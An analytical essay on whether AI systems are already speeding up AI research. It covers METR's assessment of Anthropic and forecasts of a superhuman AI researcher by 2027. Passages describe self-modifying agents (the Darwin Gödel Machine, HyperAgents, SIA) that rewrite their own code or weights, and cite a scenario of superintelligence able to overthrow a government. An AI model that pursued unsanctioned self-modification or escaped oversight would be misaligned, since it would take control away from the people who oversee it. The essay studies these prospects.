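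The same experiment provides some direct evidence on whether more effort can make up for worse judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It then did about as well as the newer Opus 5.5, at 42% higher cost. The gain was worth roughly 1.4 months of progress in models, though it is within the range of chance. Much weaker models didn't even use the time they had. OpenAI's o1 often got one solution working and then only adjusted its settings, and the expert would have needed about 7% of o1's computing budget to match o1's final result. More effort can thus make up for a small gap in judgement, but a system with much worse judgement may be unable to use the extra effort.

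Better judgement would also ease the shortage of chips, because research would need fewer experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn add this to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, each point on the Epoch index has the same effect as about 16% more computing power for experiments. In a fully automated laboratory, the loop would then sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all where experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The last stretch of automation therefore makes a large difference, which gives the threshold view some support. But the calculation concerns when the loop can sustain itself, not when it begins, and it assumes that progress on small tasks carries over to the largest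 models.

*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. The pairs were limited to those on which the researchers felt strongly, and the researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. When experts disagree this much even under these conditions, it is hard to train a model to choose research well and hard to tell when it does.

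### Programs that rewrite themselves

In all of these tests, the AI system doing the research stays the same throughout. *RSI Arena* had a second round, in which each agent got people's votes on its model and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's in people's ratings, but the median gain on benchmarks was only 2 points of the original gap. The agents never handed the research over to the models they had trained, so the improvement was repeated but not recursive.

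The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program from 2025, does include the recursive step. It starts with a simple coding agent that changes its own code to produce new agents. The program tests them on two sets of programming problems and keeps an archive of agents, from which it picks the ones to change next. Its developers reported that the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on one set and from 14% to 31% on the other. A version in which the agent writing the changes never improved did worse. So part of the gain came from agents getting better at improving agents, even though they were far below the level of a human AI researcher.

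This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that recursion can't begin before human level. EURISKO's changes to its own control code had always produced bugs, but this program's changes to itself often worked, and later agents built on them. However, the program changed only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search process were also fixed. Ord's argument that gains from such scaffolds soon run out applies here.

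Later systems can change more of themselves. *RecurSciBench* (2026) describes HyperAgents, a system from Meta that can also modify its strategy for improving itself, and SIA, which can update the weights of its underlying model as well as the software around it. A system that could make both kinds of change could in principle escape the limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Whether it does depends on whether the gains keep accumulating from round to round on work that nobody chose in advance.

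Few tests are designed to show whether weaker systems can do this research. *RSI-Env* (2026) compares several existing tests. RSIGym lets agents retrain models and change the software around them, but in its published experiments the updated system doesn't carry out the next round of research. RSI-Forge runs three sessions in a row and passes on code and notes, but the model's weights stay fixed. *RSI-Env* is meant to fill this gap by having the updated model and software continue the research, in some settings without any benchmark score to guide them.

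### How quickly the line has moved

Agents can now write code and run it on scarce chips well enough to carry out a week-long project with little help. Those are two of the five tasks that make up AI research. Agents have also reached expert level at a third, designing experiments, at least on small problems where results can be scored quickly. They are still unreliable at the fourth, judging what a result means, and the evidence of ability is weakest for the fifth, choosing the question.

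The range of research that AI systems can do grew quickly in 2026. The compute multiplier in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests doubled about every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on the scale where the best human attempt is 1. As late as December 2025, Mahajan and colleagues found in *TastyBench* that near-frontier models were "quite bad" at predicting which papers would gain citations quickly, although they suspected that citations are a poor measure of good taste.

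Other measures from the same tests have risen more slowly. The quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much computing it used, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because late improvements take up so much of the budget. If an expert uses half the budget on the last small gain, a model that ends up only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score in half the time. A company short of chips would care about the faster trend, but the slower one is a better guide to whether AI is finding things that people would not.

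Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the results of experiments, since good predictions would let a researcher skip many of them. Models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

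## How much AI already speeds up AI research

No disclosed AI system could do a researcher's whole job in late 2026. If the strict threshold view is right, the disclosed systems can't have sped up AI progress, however much code they write. An AI company can check this on itself, because it knows how quickly its models improve and how heavily its staff rely on them. But it has to measure progress directly, because people with AI assistants write far more code and feel far faster, and neither shows that better models arrive sooner.

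### What people report about their own speed

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

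That result fit the threshold view, but the tools have changed since. In METR's *February 2026 progress report*, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the range of uncertainty included no effect. Many developers had also stopped submitting tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid part of the gain.

The first trial still matters because the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence,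 because people answered with little thought and because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier staff survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and such self-reports have a poor record.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one reading of the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. On this reading, Anthropic would value all its AI assistance as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

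Counting code avoids relying on self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It adds that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line is worth as much as before and found that a researcher's total output at least doubled in every standard economic model he tried. In one simple model, coding accounts for a third of what a researcher's output depends on, so eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or two, times as much research.

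Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with him, and his assumption about quality is doubtful. When producing code takes almost no effort, people ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a chart they look at once. Eight times as many lines could therefore be worth much less than the same amount of code would have been in 2023.

Even a true gain for each researcher shrinks on its way to the company's results, because experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which

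software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research and development. If *C* stays fixed, researchers who are twice as productive make software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Researchers who really were 12 times as productive would make it only about 3.9 times as fast.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

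The alternative is to look at how fast the models themselves improve. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount, estimates of algorithmic efficiency and data on the use of AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

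This assessment is better than anything an outsider could do because it covers unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. A model can help build its successor from that day on, even if the public doesn't hear of it for months or never uses it.

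METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or to 3.

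The confidence interval understates the uncertainty about the estimate of 1.9. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how METR assumes difficulty is spread across tasks. Suppose a new model differs from its predecessor only in solving the hardest benchmark. The farther above the other benchmarks the index places that one, the more points the new model gains. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

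When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations METR offers for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the lower figure weaker evidence about Anthropic. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company catching up after a slow period can double its pace without help from AI.

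Other considerations support a real and lasting change. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. If Claude Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, later models should have fallen back towards the old trend and lowered the estimate. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that AECI had at times understated the growth in models' real-world abilities.

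The evidence makes some acceleration likely, but a doubling is quite uncertain. The 1.4 figure deserves more attention than press reports gave it, because it comes from a wider set of models and METR could not say which interpretation of it was right.

### Why training compute does not explain it

Bigger training runs have traditionally been the surest way to get a better model, so they are the obvious alternative to AI speeding up research as an explanation for Mythos Preview's jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, suggested that Anthropic might have used more training compute than its trend would predict, in which case the jump might be temporary. But the analysis lacked reliable compute figures for recent models, so it could not determine whether this was the explanation.

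METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown enormously over the year. But if it grew at the same rate as before, it should have added about as many points to the index as in earlier years, and so would not explain the faster rise.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. If a doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, gaining the extra 9 points through compute alone would take two extra doublings every year. A company that used to triple its training compute each year would have had to multiply it by 12. Growth that large would be easy to see in the company's own records.

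Ruling out compute as the cause also makes the acceleration more surprising. Suppose half of the original 10 points came from compute growth and half from better software. If compute still adds 5 points a year, software now adds 14, so software progress is almost three times as fast. METR expected an acceleration to be difficult because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably for the overall pace to rise.

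### How much of it comes from AI

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Other staff remarks suggest how AI might have sped up the research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try many more. This is the kind of partial automation that the gradual view describes.

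Tadepalli objects that METR's figure credits AI with progress that came from additional chips. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but research and development also uses chips to run experiments. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a sensible company will want about twice as many experiments and will buy or reassign chips to run them. In Greenblatt's model, the more productive researchers alone make progress about 1.46 times as fast, and the additional chips multiply that by about 1.37. Together they double the rate of progress, with 55% of the credit going to AI and 45% to compute.

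Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to METR's 80%. AI then accounts for 44% of the acceleration, additional research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%. Tadepalli quotes one of METR's interviewees, who said staff were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute.

According to the summary, he also names the weak point in his argument, which is that chips may get more expensive as a company wants more of them. Anthropic has to buy the additional chips or take them from training and paying customers. If their cost rises steeply, the company will add fewer of them, and more of the credit will go back to AI. But AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling, which he finds implausible. He finds it just as implausible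 that Anthropic failed to move its chips, because it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

This is a good objection to using METR's figure for forecasts, because it shows that the pace might not double again without many more chips. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI made research faster. If Anthropic devoted more chips to experiments only because AI had made more experiments possible, then without AI it would not have had the extra experiments or a reason to pay for them. Tadepalli himself apparently concedes that METR may have counted the chips as an effect of AI for this reason.

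The table converts these figures into research speed-ups. For example, if the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast.

| Current pace relative to the pace before October 2025 | Research speed-up if AI caused 80% of the rise | Research speed-up if AI caused 44% of the rise |
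|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The calculation assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025. If it did help, the true speed-ups are higher.

If METR is right, AI had this effect without reaching human-level research ability. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that larger autonomous contributions could come soon. So systems that can't do the whole job have probably sped up progress, and the strict threshold view is probably false.

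A defender of that view can respond in two ways. One is to accept an estimate near the bottom of the range, where AI's contribution nearly rounds to zero. Most of METR's team, which looked at more evidence than anyone else outside the company, rejected an estimate that low, but it remains possible.

The other defence of the threshold argument is that the index measures the wrong kind of progress. If models improve twice as fast at tasks with checkable answers but no faster at judging results or choosing what to study, human-level research ability need not arrive any sooner. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason the index might overestimate the acceleration. The steady trend that Jaffe and Sherburn found in the quality of models' final results also fits this defence. But better performance on checkable work already lets researchers run more experiments, and some of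 those should help improve models' judgement. The defence works only if AI's help does almost nothing to make models better at judging results or choosing what to study.

### What the redactions hide

Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions is not public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say which findings depended on removed material.

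The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need it to redo the attribution. They could then see whether training methods became more efficient at about the time staff began to rely on AI, whether some stages of training sped up more than others, and how much experiment compute grew. Without it, the 80% is an expert guess that outsiders can't check. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

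In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was free to publish. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The full report might therefore strengthen the case that AI research is accelerating without clarifying the cause.

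Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". Figures for experiment compute in that analysis would help most to settle the dispute with Tadepalli.

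METR disclosed several limits on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

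### Whether the pace keeps rising

Before November, Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's headline. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. In September, it still said it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace from AI.

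Brinsa describes what METR found in the private version of the August report. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

The two organisations disagree less than this suggests, because their factors partly measure different things. Anthropic's factor is a research speed-up. METR's factor compares the company's current pace with its past pace, and only part of that difference comes from AI. METR's central figures imply a research speed-up of about 1.7, which is still below two.

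Anthropic's automation index rose much more steeply than the pace of progress. The company said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. If that work took up none of people's time, the multiplier for partial automation would be about 1.35. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The ratings come from Anthropic's own models, and they measure who does the work, not how quickly it leads to better models. Automating tasks that don't hold up other work could speed up progress very little.

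*Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's priorities, and a person had to step in during over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is good evidence that AI below human level does useful research work at a second company. But it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result, and nobody has published an outside assessment of OpenAI like METR's.

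In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubted that the acceleration was compounding. He argued that the rate of progress had not kept climbing, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. As thezvi acknowledges, someone who looks only at released models can reasonably see one step up at Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. But thezvi thinks this account no longer works once unreleased models are included.

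Naam's objection would matter even if METR's 1.9 were exactly right. Suppose AI doubled the pace of research during 2026, and the pace then stayed there even as the models kept improving. AI below human level would have sped up progress, contrary to the strict threshold view, but the feedback would have stalled after one round. The gradual view requires better models to raise the pace again. Comparing the periods before and after October 2025 can't show whether they do, because it gives only one average for each period. METR's evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further is relevant, but it is brief and partly hidden.

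METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that progress will speed up again. Its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information, and METR is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic could still get more experiment compute, which Tadepalli suggests may be why it did not look like a bottleneck.

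## How a slow ascent changes the date of an intelligence explosion

The date of an intelligence explosion depends on how long AI takes to reach human-level research ability and how long takeoff lasts after that. These two durations can have different causes, so a long ascent doesn't imply a long takeoff. AI might need decades to match human researchers without needing decades more to far surpass them.

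### Eighteen years and six months

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses the board game Go as an example. In 1997, the best Go program in the world won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. Programs took about eighteen years to go from playing worse than a child to beating a champion, but only about six months of that passed between the first win against a professional and the win against Lee.

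Alexander added fifty years to these dates to get a scenario for AI in general. In this scenario, AI shows something like a young child's abilities in 2047, is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, and is far beyond Einstein in 2066.

Alexander also explained why the finish might be short even without feedback. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees, and only about five million more to reach humans. He took this as a sign that people differ very little on the true scale of intelligence. An AI gaining two points a year would take fifty years to get from an average person to Einstein if they scored 100 and 200, but only one year if they scored 98 and 100.

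That second scale now looks doubtful for language models. An editor's note on the FAQ says that GPT-4 outscored 89% of people on the SAT and on two law exams. More than three years after GPT-4's release, no publicly known system could do a researcher's whole job. AI has spent years inside the human range, better than most people at some tasks and worse than most at others.

The Go example proves that rapid progress can follow a long period of slow progress, but it is weak evidence that AI research will follow the same pattern. Go has one clear measure of success, and a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. Choosing a research question has neither advantage. Progress also took longer in other games. Chess programs played at amateur level in the 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

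The six months also partly reflect when people held matches. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one participant granted that a plot of AlphaGo's rating inside DeepMind from 2014 to 2018 might have shown a smooth rise. He thought this was little use to everyone outside the team, who saw a sudden jump. Both descriptions can be true, and progress in AI research could also be smooth inside companies but look sudden to outsiders if companies keep their best systems to themselves.

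Finally, Go programs did not do research on Go programs. The example therefore leaves out the feedback that matters most here, in which AI systems speed up AI research. That feedback could shorten the slow ascent as well as the final stage.

### Ten years of research

Suppose that fully automating AI research would take people ten years without AI's help. On the threshold view, AI contributes nothing until then, so the wait is ten years.

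On the gradual view, AI's help grows along the way. Suppose the research speed-up rises evenly with progress, from 1 today to *s* at full automation. Each piece of research then takes its usual time divided by the speed-up at that point. Adding up all the pieces gives

10 × ln(*s*) / (*s* − 1)

years. If the speed-up rises from 1 to 2, the wait is about 6.9 years. If it rises from 1 to 10, the wait is about 2.6 years, with the first half of the research taking 1.9 years and the second half only eight months.

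These figures depend on when AI's help arrives as well as on how large it gets. Under the multiplier for partial automation, most of the acceleration comes late. If AI's share of the work rises evenly with progress from nothing to 90%, the speed-up still ends at 10 but is only 1.8 at the halfway point, so the wait is 5.5 years instead of 2.6. Even if the share rises all the way to 100%, the wait is five years, so under this formula partial automation can at most halve the wait expected without AI's help.

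| Research left at the unaided pace | How AI's help grows | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None until the threshold | 10 |
| 10 years | Speed-up rises evenly from 1 to 2 | 6.9 |
| 10 years | Automated share rises evenly from 0% to 90% | 5.5 |
| 10 years | Speed-up rises evenly from 1 to 10 | 2.6 |
| 20 years | Speed-up rises evenly from 1 to 2 | 13.9 |

Suppose that AI far beyond human level needs another ten years of research, again at the unaided pace, and that fully automated research runs ten times as fast. Takeoff then lasts one year in every case. On the threshold view, it ends eleven years from now. If the speed-up has risen evenly from 1 to 10, it ends after about 3.6 years. Without help from weaker systems, the change is more abrupt but comes more than seven years later.

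This fits Christiano's claim in *Takeoff speeds* that a gradual takeoff brings more change early on. In the example, part of that change is that stronger systems arrive earlier.

In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky objected that the comparison holds fixed the date when superintelligence comes within reach. He said that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect AI's large effects later than people who expect a sudden one. This is a fair objection to using the example as a forecast. Someone who thinks one missing insight separates today's AI from an explosion might believe that only two years of research are left. The threshold view would then put human-level research ability two years away, earlier than any row of the table. The shape of the ascent changes the date only relative to a given amount of remaining research, and people also disagree about that amount.

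### When progress itself is slow

An ascent can also be slow because research is hard or resources are short. In the last row of the table, AI doubles the pace of research by the end, as in the second row, but there is twice as much research to do, and the wait is longer than on the threshold view with ten years of research left. Halving the unaided pace has the same effect as doubling the remaining work, so a shortage of chips or money can postpone an explosion even if AI's help keeps growing.

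People who find a slow ascent reassuring often have this kind in mind. Whether takeoff would also be slow depends on why the ascent is slow. A lasting chip shortage would probably slow both, because automated researchers need chips for their experiments too. But if the ascent is slow because AI lacks one difficult ability, such as choosing research questions, takeoff could be quick once AI acquires it, since everything else would already be in place.

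The capability index alone does not distinguish these cases, but an observer could partly tell them apart by estimating how fast AI companies would progress without AI. If the index rises steadily while that unaided pace falls, AI's help is hiding a slowdown. If the index rises slowly and AI helps little, progress is simply slow.

### How the forecasts moved

Davidson's 2023 estimate, as Astral Codex Ten (2023) reported it, was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs across the whole economy to being able to do all of them, then up to another year to become significantly superhuman. The estimate did not include a start date for the three years.

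Later forecasts have mostly focused on AI research, which companies may automate before most other work. Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect this order. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The companies that would automate it also know it better than they know other kinds of work, and automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors.

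The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its dates several times. It published its first scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. Alexander, who helped with the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In his summary, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence follows by early 2028. The scenario combines an ascent lasting years with a takeoff of less than a year.

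In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate all coding. In August 2026, the group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter.

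METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes.

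The largest revisions in both directions thus depended on how much AI below human level speeds up research. When the group thought the effect was smaller, its forecast dates moved years later, and when METR's report suggested a larger effect, they moved earlier again. The ten-year calculation would predict these shifts, but the threshold view cannot explain them.

### The update of November 2026

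Under the AI Futures Project's definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Because this compares whole teams, the AI researchers could win partly by being faster and more numerous, but they would have to cover every part of the job, including choosing what to study.

The forecast applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a large condition because Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments acted on this advice, a later date would not count against the forecast.

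The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such a system could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters agree on the first step, the superhuman AI researcher, but the range shows how much they disagree about the step after it. They think the interval between the two steps might be short, since both could happen within one year.

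METR's estimates imply a research speed-up of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The speed-up was also about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If METR's estimates are right, a result this unlikely under the model is a good reason to change the model.

Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several ways to see what the new figure implied. The table gives the resulting dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

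| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

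The straight-line method projects AI's recent pace of improvement forward and assumes no further acceleration from automation, so even people who doubt that the loop is getting stronger can use it. It would still give a date in 2027 if Naam was right that the pace of progress had stopped increasing. The date depends on the recent pace lasting and research taste improving along with everything else.

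But all the methods use METR's estimate or data from inside Anthropic, so an error in either could affect several dates at once. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration, the research speed-up is about 1.3, which is presumably much closer to what the group's model predicted. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling mistakes, but they think any mistakes are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

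The earliest date, February 2027, is the least convincing. In the full model's median case, it depends on AI's research taste having already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. AI could design small experiments that well when a quick test scored them, but it was much less reliable on open-ended work, as the two rejected papers suggest. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the cases in which the speed-up had been 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, the dates were later, because those figures implied slower growth than is usually required to reach 1.7 in the model.

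Christiano also expects rapid change, although he made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in which he predicts much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Dwarkesh Patel summarised his view as a one in three chance, if there is no slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described a decade ago. Christiano still holds his view of how the ascent works, which never implied that its end was far away.

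### Where slower forecasts differ

People who take the new evidence seriously disagree about how far it should move the date. The writer thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks the AI Futures Project has moved in the right direction but perhaps too far, because past measurements are noisy and small errors in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

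The date is sensitive to the final speed-up. In the ten-year example, the wait grows from 2.6 years to 6.9 if the final speed-up is 2 instead of 10. Speed-ups would be close to 1 for the first few months in both cases, so an early observer would have trouble telling them apart.

Alexander's forecast is slower and concerns a different milestone. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. A company could automate its AI research well before that, so part of the gap between his dates and Lifland's comes from the definitions. The rest comes mainly from recursive self-improvement, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He argues that nobody knows what happens to progress when there is far more AI talent than computing power, and that it might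 stop completely or speed up enormously.

He also has more specific reasons for expecting later dates. AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range because people have produced less training data at that level. He also expects the world's supply of computing power to become tight around 2028, which could slow progress if better algorithms have depended on more chips. Either would slow the ascent by slowing progress itself, and so postpone the explosion.

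#### Whether Anthropic is typical

METR studied only one company. OpenAI published its own data in November 2026. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI's models had begun to improve only slightly faster. Yet the company's researchers found AI's help very valuable, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

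This weakens the case for 2027 because OpenAI also uses highly capable AI throughout its research. If AI were the main cause of a doubling at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect too. A slower OpenAI would not by itself delay the first superhuman AI researcher, since that date depends on whichever company gets there first. Anthropic's rise may have come partly from catching up, which METR considered possible. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be better at research, or its staff may use them better. The published figures aren't enough to decide between these explanations, partly because Anthropic removed so much of METR's evidence.

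Spending may also have caused the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Their analysis does not settle how much came from AI. If spending was the main cause, the pace will hold only while spending keeps growing, and extending the recent trend to the end of 2027 assumes that spending will keep growing until then.

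#### Whether tests reflect real research

Naam mainly objects that forecasters rely on tests much tidier than real work. He reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time at real tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert the capability index into METR's task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The task length in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too long.

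A constant gap would matter less than these ratios suggest, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. If task lengths keep doubling every 131 days, as METR's have since 2023, AI will handle real tasks of any given length less than two years after it handles test tasks of that length. A growing gap would matter much more, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success rose much more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend implied. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but if the difference persists, the delay will grow every year.

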